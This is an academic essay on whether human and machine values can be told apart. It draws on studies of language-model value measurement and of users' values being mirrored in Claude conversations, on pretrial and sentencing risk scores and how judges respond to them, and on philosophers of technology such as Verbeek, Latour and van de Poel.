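Asking a model to speak for a particular culture doesn't remove these problems. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of national cultures with survey data on six dimensions. The descriptions clustered near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from the survey results. Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would. With one style of prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised for the task, they were still 1.94 times as far, so on average people from another country were a better guide to a country's answers than the models were.

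### Acquired preferences or values?

Even if the measurements were flawless, Heylighen would still say that models have "acquired preferences" and not "inherent values". He argues that living things must keep producing and repairing themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that reject bad options before those options can kill them. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without waiting to learn whether it is poisonous. He thinks value originates in the difference between what helps an organism keep going and what threatens it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If its data centre lost power, the model would stop, and in his view it would take no steps to restore the supply. It produces text for people, in pursuit of goals that people set.

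The disagreement is narrower than these phrases suggest. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences" and grants that AI systems have implicit values, in the sense that they favour some responses over others. He thinks they lack a drive behind those preferences. The word "acquired" doesn't settle much either, since the honest daughter also acquired her honesty, at least in part. His argument rests on the claim that values need a basis in self-maintenance, but people sometimes value things that destroy them. A hunger striker, for example, may care more about a cause than about staying alive. Heylighen could reply that only creatures shaped by the need to survive could come to care about a cause. That may be true of every creature so far, but it doesn't show that nothing else could have values.

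Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model has a value system "in a meaningful sense" if its rankings are coherent and guide its choices. They reject the view that models merely parrot opinions from their training data, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes as a common assumption. One advantage of their standard is that researchers can apply it without first deciding whether a model has feelings. Models can also fail it, and Khan and colleagues and *Incoherent Values?* give reasons to think they sometimes do. This evidence has little bearing on Heylighen's position, because he holds that organisms never combine their many concerns into a single scale of utility. For him, a close fit to such a scale would not make a model more like something with values.

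A different problem for the coherence standard comes from an experiment in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician and repeated the forced choices. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its rankings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its rankings as Donald Trump. The same trained model can therefore produce quite different rankings depending on the role it is given. A defender of the standard can answer that the model's own ranking is the one it gives when nobody assigns it a role, but a sceptic can reply that training has already assigned it the role of "helpful assistant".

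The weaker notion of value seems sufficient for determining whose priorities shape a decision. If a model reliably gives career more space than relationships, the advice the woman gets favors career, whether or not the model has anything at stake. The stronger notion matters more for Heylighen's other question, whether a model can suffer.

Training partly explains where a model's priorities come from. Most come from the millions of authors who wrote its training text, the raters who judged its outputs, and whoever wrote its specification, rather than from the person using it. It is often impossible to tell which of these people a given priority came from.

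Retraining can change a language model's preferences without changing any person's. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on questions it had not seen rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from American census data, so the retrained model's preferences should not be taken for the public's. In the other direction, the model's trained weights stay fixed during a conversation, whatever the user types.

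### When a model repeats the user's value

Forced-choice tests leave out the user, whereas Huang and colleagues studied a week of users' conversations from February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had a Claude model label the values in each conversation and found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses. Helpfulness was the most common, appearing in 23.4 percent of conversations, followed by professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Other values depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice.

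When users showed values that Claude could respond to, it supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them in about one case in twelve. Mirroring, in which the same value appears on both sides of a conversation, occurred in 20.1 percent of supportive conversations, 15.3 percent of those where Claude reframed the user's concern, and 1.2 percent of those where it strongly resisted. These figures probably understate mirroring, because they include only values that users stated outright and seem to require matching labels, so "honesty" answered with "truthfulness" would not count.

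The effect is much larger for particular values. The table compares how often Claude expressed a value overall with how often it did so when the user had stated that value. The first three rows are among the ten values that Claude mirrored most. The second figure for authenticity was calculated from the researchers' published totals.

| Value | Claude expressed it, all conversations | Claude expressed it, when the user stated it |
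|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 69.1% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 54.8% |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | 58.8% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | about 43% |

Claude was about three times as likely as usual to express professionalism when the user had stated it, and more than ten times as likely to express analytical rigor when the user had stated that. The user's words probably often caused the difference, but the task may explain some of it. Someone who wants help with a job application is likely to mention professionalism, and a competent reply is likely to display it whether or not they do. Huang and colleagues assume that Claude usually follows the user, since the user speaks first, but their data do not record who expressed a value first.

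The way they counted values creates a further difficulty. They told the labelling model to credit Claude with a value when Claude introduced it, but also when Claude endorsed a user's value and helped the user achieve it. If the woman writes that family comes first for her, and Claude helps her plan around her family, the labelling model can record "family" as a value for both of them. This is a sensible way to describe the reply, but it is ambiguous as a measure of Claude's own priorities, because the same entry could come from a model that stresses family with everyone or from one that stresses whatever its user has just mentioned.

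In the second case, the content of the value is the user's, and the machine has a general readiness to support what users care about. That readiness is itself a machine value, and ratings from pleased users are a likely source of it. But, like helping a user act on her own values, it can't be defined without reference to what she values.

The readiness is also selective, since Claude disproportionately put up strong resistance to users who expressed "moral nihilism" or "rule-breaking", typically answering with values such as ethical boundaries and harm prevention. These cases are better evidence of Claude's priorities because the values in its replies plainly did not come from the user. But they made up only 3.0 percent of conversations, and many involved requests for harmful or explicit material, so we can learn little from them about how Claude weighs a promotion against a relationship.

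Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8 percent of conversations, compared with 27.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and strongly resisted them in 9.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent. People used Opus more for fiction and academic writing, which could account for much of the difference. In creative writing conversations alone, Opus still gave strong support more often, at 58.7 percent compared with 40.2 percent in the mostly Sonnet sample, but it did not resist more often. The difference in support therefore seems to depend partly on the model, while the difference in resistance may have come from what people asked for.

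An experiment could better separate a model's own priorities from its deference to the user. Researchers could give the same model the same job offer many times, with the user saying in some versions that family comes first, in others that her career does, and in the rest nothing about either. If the model's emphasis changes with her statement, they have measured deference. If it emphasizes career whatever she says, they have found a priority of the model's own. The versions with no stated value would show what the model emphasizes by default. Without this comparison, a value the model repeats from the user is good evidence that it will go along with her, but weak evidence that it would have raised the value unprompted.

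## Leaving prediction to the machine and values to the person

Since it is hard to establish what values software has, one response is to give it a job that seems to require none. The software estimates how likely an event is, and a person decides how much of that risk to accept. This is probably the most common practical proposal for keeping human and machine values apart, and American courts have used versions of it for years.

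After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. A risk score estimates how likely the defendant is, if released, to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes how policy documents and court rulings divide the work. The score is meant to improve the judge's prediction, and the judge weighs that prediction against other things, such as the defendant's liberty. Supporters assume that the score doesn't affect how the judge weighs them.

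### A threshold for detention

A little decision theory shows where the judge's values come in. Let p be the probability that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. L_F is the loss from releasing someone who does so, and L_D is the loss from detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. Release then has an expected loss of p·L_F and detention an expected loss of (1 − p)·L_D, so the judge should detain when

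p·L_F > (1 − p)·L_D

Adding p·L_D to both sides gives p·(L_D + L_F) > L_D. The judge should therefore detain anyone whose probability exceeds the threshold

t = L_D / (L_D + L_F)

Suppose a judge thinks a wrong release is four times as bad as a needless detention. With losses of 4 and 1, her threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. Losses of 400 and 100 would give the same threshold, because only the ratio matters. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. The two judges can agree that a defendant's probability is 0.3 and still disagree about whether to jail him. The probability p and the threshold t therefore mean different things, and in principle one can be changed without changing the other, since a better estimate of p gives neither judge a reason to change t.

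The arrangement fails if the tool gives the judge a label instead of a number. Suppose it labels people "high risk" only when their predicted risk is 0.3 or higher. Since L_F / L_D = (1 − t) / t, a threshold of 0.3 implies a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. A judge who detains exactly the people with the label therefore acts as if a wrong release were about 2.33 times as bad as a needless detention, even if she believes it is four times as bad.

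| Probability | Expected loss from release (L_F = 4) | Expected loss from detention (L_D = 1) | Her own rule | Following the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Release | Release |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Detain | Release |
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.65 | Detain | Detain |

The defendant at 0.25 is released, although the judge would have kept him in jail based on her own values. She may not notice the conflict, because "not high risk" sounds like a fact about him. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that choosing a cut-off is a normative decision. Someone has to decide, for example, whether violent crimes should have a lower cut-off.

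Dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which includes both scores and a recommendation. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain that these scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own framework, which incorporates local circumstances and values, to turn them into a recommendation. So the values in the recommendation come from whoever wrote the framework, and the judge may not share them.

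The threshold rule also makes moral assumptions. It counts no loss when a judge detains someone who would have offended, even though jail takes away that person's liberty before any court has convicted him. The judge can't use statistics to decide whether she should count that loss. If she counts a loss of 1 for every detention, she should detain when p·L_F > L_D, and her threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

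Another assumption is that the intervention works. That is reasonable for jail, but judges often set cash bail instead, and people can offend after paying it. Imai and colleagues therefore sort defendants into four groups by when the police would rearrest them: in neither case, only if the judge releases them without bail, only if the judge sets bail, or in both cases. An ordinary risk score treats two men alike if each has a 0.4 chance of rearrest without bail, even if bail would reduce one man's chance to 0.1 and leave the other's unchanged.

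Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would cover the likely outcome of each decision. The machine would have more to predict, and people would have to spell out more of their values. Even with two decisions and two outcomes, someone must assign eight utilities, which can include regret for imposing bail on a person who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail, so the method needs strong assumptions, for example that researchers have seen everything relevant that the judge saw.

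### Values inside the probability

The main philosophical objection to treating p as a plain fact comes from a debate about science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

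In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research. If toxicologists cannot tell whether a growth in a rat's liver is malignant, they still have to record it as malignant or benign, and each choice makes a different kind of mistake more likely in the final result.

The label "high risk" is a clear case of Rudner's problem. In 1956, Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. Under his proposal, a tool would report a probability such as 0.25, which judges with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 could both use. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.25 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.25. Jeffrey can answer that estimating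 is different from accepting.

But someone has to make several other choices before a tool can produce a number. Developers have to decide which event it predicts, and they usually choose rearrest or a new conviction because courts and police keep records of those. Many crimes never enter the records, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the size of the gap varies with police resources. If police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, its residents may get a higher predicted risk than people elsewhere who behave in the same way. Missed court dates are easier to measure but less serious than most of what judges worry about.

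Developers also choose the inputs. A model that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk, but a model that includes it treats a man and a woman with identical records differently. Developers must also decide which errors to tolerate. When groups have different rates of reoffending, no useful model can satisfy every measure of fairness. For example, its predictions cannot be equally accurate for both groups and also be wrong equally often for people in each group who would not reoffend. Some developers add fairness constraints during training, which changes individual defendants' predicted risk.

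Even the claim that an outcome is predictable enough to use carries inductive risk, so how much evidence to demand depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or reject the claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge whose results suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is mistaken, governments may miss chances to help people more effectively. Wrongly concluding that lives are highly predictable may instead lead governments to waste money and harm the people they meant to help.

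These points do less damage than the slogan "algorithms are not neutral" suggests. Once someone has fixed the event, the population and the inputs, whether a quarter of such defendants get rearrested is a factual question, with the same answer for a strict judge and a lenient one. Jeffrey's reply therefore protects p from disagreements about t, but a judge is still subject to other people's views about which event matters. If she cares mainly about violence and the number covers arrests for any jailable offence, somebody else has decided for her what counts as a failed release.

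A separate probability for each clearly defined outcome would help. The PSA distinguishes three outcomes, but a score of 4 out of 6 is not a probability that a judge can compare with a threshold. Using several numbers properly also takes time, and judges often decide these cases in a few minutes.

### Whether a score changes the weight of risk

Seeing even an accurate probability could change the judge's values by making her care more about risk. Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 people recruited through an American website for paid online tasks. About half considered criminal defendants, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each group, some saw a risk score from 0 to 100 percent and the rest did not.

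If people decide differently after seeing a score, they may have changed their estimate of the risk or the weight they give to it. To tell which had changed, Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the others make decisions. They then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to approximate the risk that the decision-makers perceived. Asking the same people for both an estimate and a decision would have drawn their attention to risk, which was the effect under study.

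In the loan decisions, the score reduced participants' average estimate of an applicant's chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Simulations suggest that rejections would have fallen from about 22 to 15 percent if participants had kept weighing risk as before. Instead, rejections stayed at about 23 percent because participants had become more cautious. At any given level of perceived risk, the odds of rejection were about twice as high with the score as without it. For example, an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 percent chance with it.

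The score made decisions about defendants depend more strongly on perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, the chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for defendants with a perceived risk of 30 percent and rose by 8.7 points for those at 60 percent. In simulations, this change lowered detention rates for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between those rates by 1.9 points.

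The threshold rule suggests that these are different kinds of change. From the published coefficients one can calculate the perceived risk at which a typical participant was equally likely to detain and to release. It was about 46 percent without the score and 45 percent with it, so participants kept nearly the same threshold and applied it more sharply. For loans, the corresponding point fell from about 69 to 52 percent. That implies that the loss from a default, relative to the loss from a needless rejection, roughly doubled. (Few applicants seemed that risky, so both loan figures are extrapolations.)

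The loan experiment is better evidence than the defendant experiment that a score can change a value priority. The steeper curve for defendants could have another cause. People's estimates of risk probably varied more without a score, which would make their decisions look less responsive to the average estimate than they were to each person's own. Green and Chen argue that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made participants more confident. A wider spread of estimates would not easily explain why loan decisions became harsher at every level of risk.

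The participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it. All the participants were laypeople deciding about strangers on a screen, without a judge's training, professional habits or real defendants.

### Officials and their scores

In court, by contrast, judges often disregard scores. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing nonviolent felony offenders. It recommended an alternative to jail or prison for those who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendations therefore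 influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

Judges departed from the tool most clearly for young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. After Virginia adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac, in the later version of their study, published in 2024, call such departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". The tool did not clearly reduce reoffending, probably in part because judges were reluctant to jail young people.

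A judge could express some of this leniency in the threshold rule. If she thinks a needless jail term does twice as much harm to a nineteen-year-old as to a forty-year-old, L_D is 2 for the younger man, and his threshold is 2/6, or about 0.33. Blame fits the rule less well, because it concerns what the defendant has already done. This poor fit mattered in Virginia, where judges were sentencing defendants and could properly consider punishment.

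The first randomised field trial of a pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), covered 1,891 cases in Wisconsin. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but the rates of wrong releases and needless bail did not change significantly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an experimental study of PSA recommendations, adds that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. The null result concerns only errors, so it leaves open whether the recommendations changed how judges weighed risk.

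Judges in a newer trial in Utah were much stricter than the framework's recommendations. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. Each file was randomly assigned to include the PSA or not. In 52.7 percent of all cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent of all cases with it, judges demanded cash bail although the framework's recommendation would have been release. Among defendants with a recommendation for release, judges released about 20 percent when they could not see the recommendation and about 28 percent when they could.

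Utah's judges may give public safety more weight than the framework does, but their decisions alone don't show that. In Stevenson and Doleac's interviews, many Virginia judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than needlessly detaining someone. If Utah's judges feel the same pressure, the L_F behind their decisions includes damage to their own careers, which they might not defend as a reason to keep anyone in jail.

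In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how officials reason about scores, using transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Randomly selected teams saw a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance.

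The transcripts covered 207 reports, and teams received the score with only some of them. The researchers found two decisions that changed because of a high score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on a family's history or missed the context. These objections are to the prediction, so they are poor evidence that the caseworkers were defending a different view of acceptable risk. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool either.

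There seems to be no comparable field study of judges who take advice from language models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models and set-ups as judges rather than as advisers, giving them the facts, the legal issue and arguments from both sides. Prediction would be harder to separate from values in written advice than in a score. A judge can compare a score of 0.25 with her own threshold, but calling a defendant's record "troubling" combines an estimate with an evaluation. The woman with the job offer could ask her model only for probabilities, such as the chance that her partner would find work in the new city. She would still have to decide which probabilities to ask for, and much of what she wants to know, such as whether the move would be fair to him, is not an event that anyone could count.

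### When a departure reveals a value

A judge who jails a man with a risk score of 0.15 may accept that figure and have a threshold of 0.1. Or she may have a threshold of 0.2 but think the real risk is 0.3, because the police report mentions threats that the score does not reflect. Her decisions depend on both her estimate of the risk and her threshold, so they are not enough on their own to separate her values from her estimate. Decisions can also serve aims that the researcher has not counted, such as punishment, which economists call an omitted payoff problem.

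Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules with a few factors, such as age and earlier warrants, reproduced most of the decisions. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a stable difference, which could reflect different values or different beliefs about how young people behave.

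Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of decisions fitted none of the good simple rules. Manchanda and colleagues checked the records for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. So a decision that looks odd may not reflect the magistrate's values or an error by the magistrate.

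Error is easier to establish where the law restricts what judges may consider. In the New York bail cases that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2018, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk. If these judges had differed only in having a lower threshold for jailing, the extra people should have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also released defendants with a 75 percent risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Unless the judges knew a lot that the data omitted, their values do not explain these decisions.

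A study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. If they jailed these people because they expected them to flee, they made a factual mistake, from which we can infer little about how much they value liberty.

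Consistency doesn't show whether a pattern in a judge's decisions reflects her values either. In Virginia, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. That pattern is as systematic as leniency towards the young, but few judges would defend it as a standard. If a judge would reject the pattern once she saw it in her own decisions, she has failed to act on her values. If she would stand by it, it reflects a bad value that she holds.

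The most direct test is to give a judge a reliable probability for the outcome she cares about and see whether she changes her decision. If she jailed the out-of-state defendant because she expected him to flee, a low figure should change her mind. If she accepts that a nineteen-year-old is more likely than most to offend again and still spares him jail because of his youth, that is good evidence that her leniency reflects her values. Green and Chen's loan experiment complicates the test, because the figure that corrects her estimate may also change how much the risk matters to her.

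## The argument that human and machine values cannot be separated

In Green and Chen's loan experiment, a risk score seemed to change how much people cared about risk. Some philosophers and sociologists would expect this, because they think that tools always help to form the values of the people who use them. Their work suggests a more radical argument, on which human values and machine values cannot be separated at all:

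1. Values exist only in practices of valuing, the activities in which people judge some things better than others.
2. Technologies are parts of those practices and change them.
3. So nobody can specify a human value apart from the technology its holder uses, or a machine's value apart from its users.

Few writers state the argument this bluntly, but each premise has serious defenders. If the conclusion is true, it is a mistake to ask whether a priority belongs to the woman with the job offer or to her language model.

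### What ultrasound does to a decision

The best-developed case for the second premise concerns pregnancy scans. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) uses them to defend mediation theory, which develops the work of the philosopher Don Ihde. The theory holds that technologies help shape both the world people perceive and the people themselves. A radio telescope, for instance, detects radiation that nobody can see, so astronomers have no direct view to compare with its images.

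When Verbeek wrote, Dutch hospitals and midwives offered two routine scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for other defects while abortion was still legal under certain conditions. A fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby and seems to float free of its mother's body. Verbeek argues that parents therefore come to see it as a person. The measurements also make it a possible patient, and the results leave its parents to decide whether it will be born. Parents can't fully escape this role, because declining a scan is also a choice, and those who want to know only the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face. Verbeek concludes that moral intentions always belong to people and technologies together, never to people alone.

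The scan clearly changes what parents have to decide, but they could make that decision using values they already held. Verbeek cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects, such as a harelip. These couples may have applied a standard they already had to a fact that earlier couples could not have known.

The follow-up test for Down's syndrome is a better example. Amniocentesis causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases, and Verbeek says this risk is often higher than the risk it is meant to rule out. Suppose a couple has a 1 in 500 chance of having a child with Down's syndrome and would end the pregnancy after a positive result. If we ignore the comfort of knowing, the test makes sense for them only if they regard the birth as more than twice as bad as the miscarriage, because 1/250 is twice 1/500. That is a definite value priority,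 and hardly anyone had reason to form it before the test existed. But we can describe it as two outcomes and their weights, without mentioning a scanner.

The scan's contribution also depends on its setting. Verbeek grants that the scan may encourage abortion, by letting parents prevent suffering, or discourage it, by strengthening their attachment to the fetus. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require women to have a scan and be shown the images before an abortion, on the assumption that seeing the fetus changes how they act towards it. The same machine is part of a very different practice under such a law than in a Dutch screening programme.

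Verbeek follows Michel Foucault in treating freedom as how people relate to whatever shapes them, so parents are free to use a scan only to date the pregnancy, have every test, or refuse them all. Some may refuse because they believe that nobody may end unborn life. Verbeek describes such people as guided by norms that exist separately from the situation in which they apply them. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument's conclusion. If parents can use a norm they already hold to decide what role the scan should have, somebody can specify that norm without referring to the scan.

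### Latour's seat belt and Collins's objection

The sociologist Bruno Latour, a leading figure in actor-network theory, describes people and things in the same terms. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) recounts trying to drive without a seat belt. The alarm was so unpleasant that he fastened it after twenty seconds, and he asks whether the morality was in him or in the car. He then had his mechanics disconnect the sensor, but engineers invented a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. He concludes that he, the car, the engineers and the police together make him moral.

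Latour uses "delegation" to mean the transfer of a task to a person or a thing. To keep a door shut, a building's owners can train every visitor to close it, pay a porter or fit a spring. A strong spring slams the door, so regular users learn to keep their distance, while newcomers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour a device requires of people its "prescription". He thinks people have delegated "values, duties, and ethics" as well as physical work to things.

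Latour's examples support the second premise, but the parties in them can still be told apart. He works out what a thing contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it, which is an imagined intervention. The seat-belt story includes a real intervention, in which mechanics disconnected the sensor. Latour's behaviour then changed, but his dislike of being forced to behave did not. As far as the story goes, the alarm had controlled what he did without altering what he valued.

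Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked this way of describing things in *Epistemological chicken*. In *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) replied to the charge that they had brought back naturalism and technical determinism. Naturalism is roughly the view that nature settles what scientists believe, and technical determinism is roughly the view that technology drives society. Latour and Callon claimed that only their programme could resolve a difficulty their critics had created for themselves.

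Harry Collins also argues for treating people and machines differently, and Lilley applies his argument to software in *The “Human-Machine” Schism in STS*. Collins holds that machines only behave, whereas people also act intentionally, and that some human actions require a feel for social nuance that people get only by living in a culture. He thinks the divide will last as long as machines lack that socialisation. When software fails, he would hold people responsible, whereas actor-network theorists would be more likely to spread responsibility across a network that includes technicians, salespeople, routines and regulators.

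Language models make Collins's argument harder to apply, because they learn from a vast record of human culture and handle a good deal of social nuance. He could answer that learning from what people have written is different from growing up among them.

The argument about values doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. People and machines could deserve equal treatment and still have separate values, just as two sisters can be equally human and have different values. Actor-network theory also claims that people and machines get their qualities from their relations to each other. This claim matters more to the argument because, if it is true of values, it would support a strong version of the first premise.

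### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, describe how values depend on practice. Building on the philosopher John Dewey, they define values as devices for evaluating things. People carry these values over from earlier experience and partly share them with others. A value may change when people meet an "indeterminate situation", one that feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. People's immediate reactions then conflict with the values they bring, so they try out a judgment and see whether it resolves the situation.

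In a simple example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is hungry and wants all four, but she also values sharing. She concludes that taking three is fair because Bob is less hungry. Van de Poel and Kudina call this process value dynamism if her reading of fairness applies only to the lunch. They call it value adaptation if Jane and many other people begin to distribute other goods by need as well. Value emergence would occur if people who had no idea of sharing developed one after repeated quarrels over food.

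They apply the same scheme to technology. In 2013 Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and promised wearers control over their own data. People nearby worried that they couldn't tell whether a wearer was recording them. The internet made old photographs and criminal records easy to find, and in 2014 Europeans gained a right to have some of that material removed. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, adds explainability, which people came to treat as a value because machine-learning systems were opaque. The last column of the table gives one possible wording of each value.

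| Value | Kind of change | What prompted it | A wording that names no technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Mainly dynamism | Google Glass | Not being recorded without knowing it |
| Being forgotten | Adaptation | Permanent online records | Not having one's past held against one for ever |
| Sustainability | Emergence | Technological disasters and environmental damage | Developing without ruining the earth for later generations |
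| Explainability | Probably emergence | Opaque machine learning | Being able to learn the reasons for a decision |

These classifications are open to dispute. Van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge that a British law of 1974 already let some offenders leave their convictions behind, so the internet may have given an old value a new use. People also wanted reasons from judges long before they wanted them from software. Van de Poel and Kudina add that technology can change values only indirectly, by creating situations that may prompt people to rethink them.

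This account supports a modest reading of the first premise, that there would be no values if nobody had ever valued anything. People who explain value by normative reasons would reject even that as a claim about what is valuable, but it is plausible as a claim about what people value. The conclusion needs a stronger reading, that a value consists in the part it plays in a particular practice, including the tools used in it. Van de Poel and Kudina's definition counts against the stronger reading. If Jane can take a standard of fairness from lunch and apply it to dividing an inheritance, the standard is not tied to either practice, although she may have to reinterpret it each time.

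### Co-production instead of embedding

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, come closer to the stronger reading. They argue that designers cannot embed values in AI, because a computer program is a string of ones and zeros, while a value is a social notion whose meaning people keep reinterpreting. They prefer to see AI as a sociotechnical system, made up of the program and the people who design, use and interpret it. In their account, technology and society shape each other within that system, a process they call co-production, and people attribute values to the system because of its effects.

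Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which a social network showed to fewer women than men. The network sold advertising space by auction, and advertisers of consumer goods bid more for young women's attention. The program could produce the difference without a rule that favoured men. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore seem right that someone who looked only for a biased line of code would misunderstand the outcome.

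Their argument from ones and zeros is less convincing. A contract is ink on paper, and its words mean something only because people share a language, yet we can still say which clause protects the tenant. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that programmers may agree to treat a line of code as an instance of a value, but they think it is misleading to talk this way in public. Their concern about confusion does not show that such talk is always false.

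Johnson and Verdicchio also raise a problem for van de Poel's design account, using the example of Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Its designers intend it to protect Israeli lives, while other people see it as a tool of domination. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether, if attackers find a way past the system, the value of protecting lives has been "disembedded" and replaced by its opposite, although nobody has changed the code. On the design account, the system has lost its value if it fails even when used properly, but it has not gained the opposite value, because nobody designed it to cause Israeli deaths.

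Even if machines have only the values people attribute to them, those people need not be the machine's users. In the advertising case, the advertisers who paid for space can attribute values to the system, but so can the women who never saw the advertisement and the critics who called the system biased. A machine's values might then depend on what somebody thinks is important without depending on its user's values.

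### The step from practices to meanings

The conclusion does not follow from modest versions of the premises. A technology can be part of a practice without being part of every value in that practice. Marriage involves registry offices, for example, but one can describe a wife's loyalty without mentioning them. Some values do seem impossible to describe without mentioning a technology, such as the value a programmer places on explainability in machine learning. But describing this value does not require mentioning the machine's values, because the programmer wants to know why a system rejects loan applications regardless of whether it favours caution or profit.

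Using cases of value change to support the argument raises a further problem. To say that Google Glass changed how people understood privacy, one has to say what they meant by it before and after, which would be impossible if nobody could specify privacy apart from the technology. Some people called Glass "the end of privacy as we know it", so they were judging the new device by a standard they already had. This counts against a possible reply that people had one value before Glass and another afterwards, each tied to the devices of its time. Kudina, in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, argues that values co-evolve with people, technologies and the world around them, which also requires a way to identify the things that evolve together.

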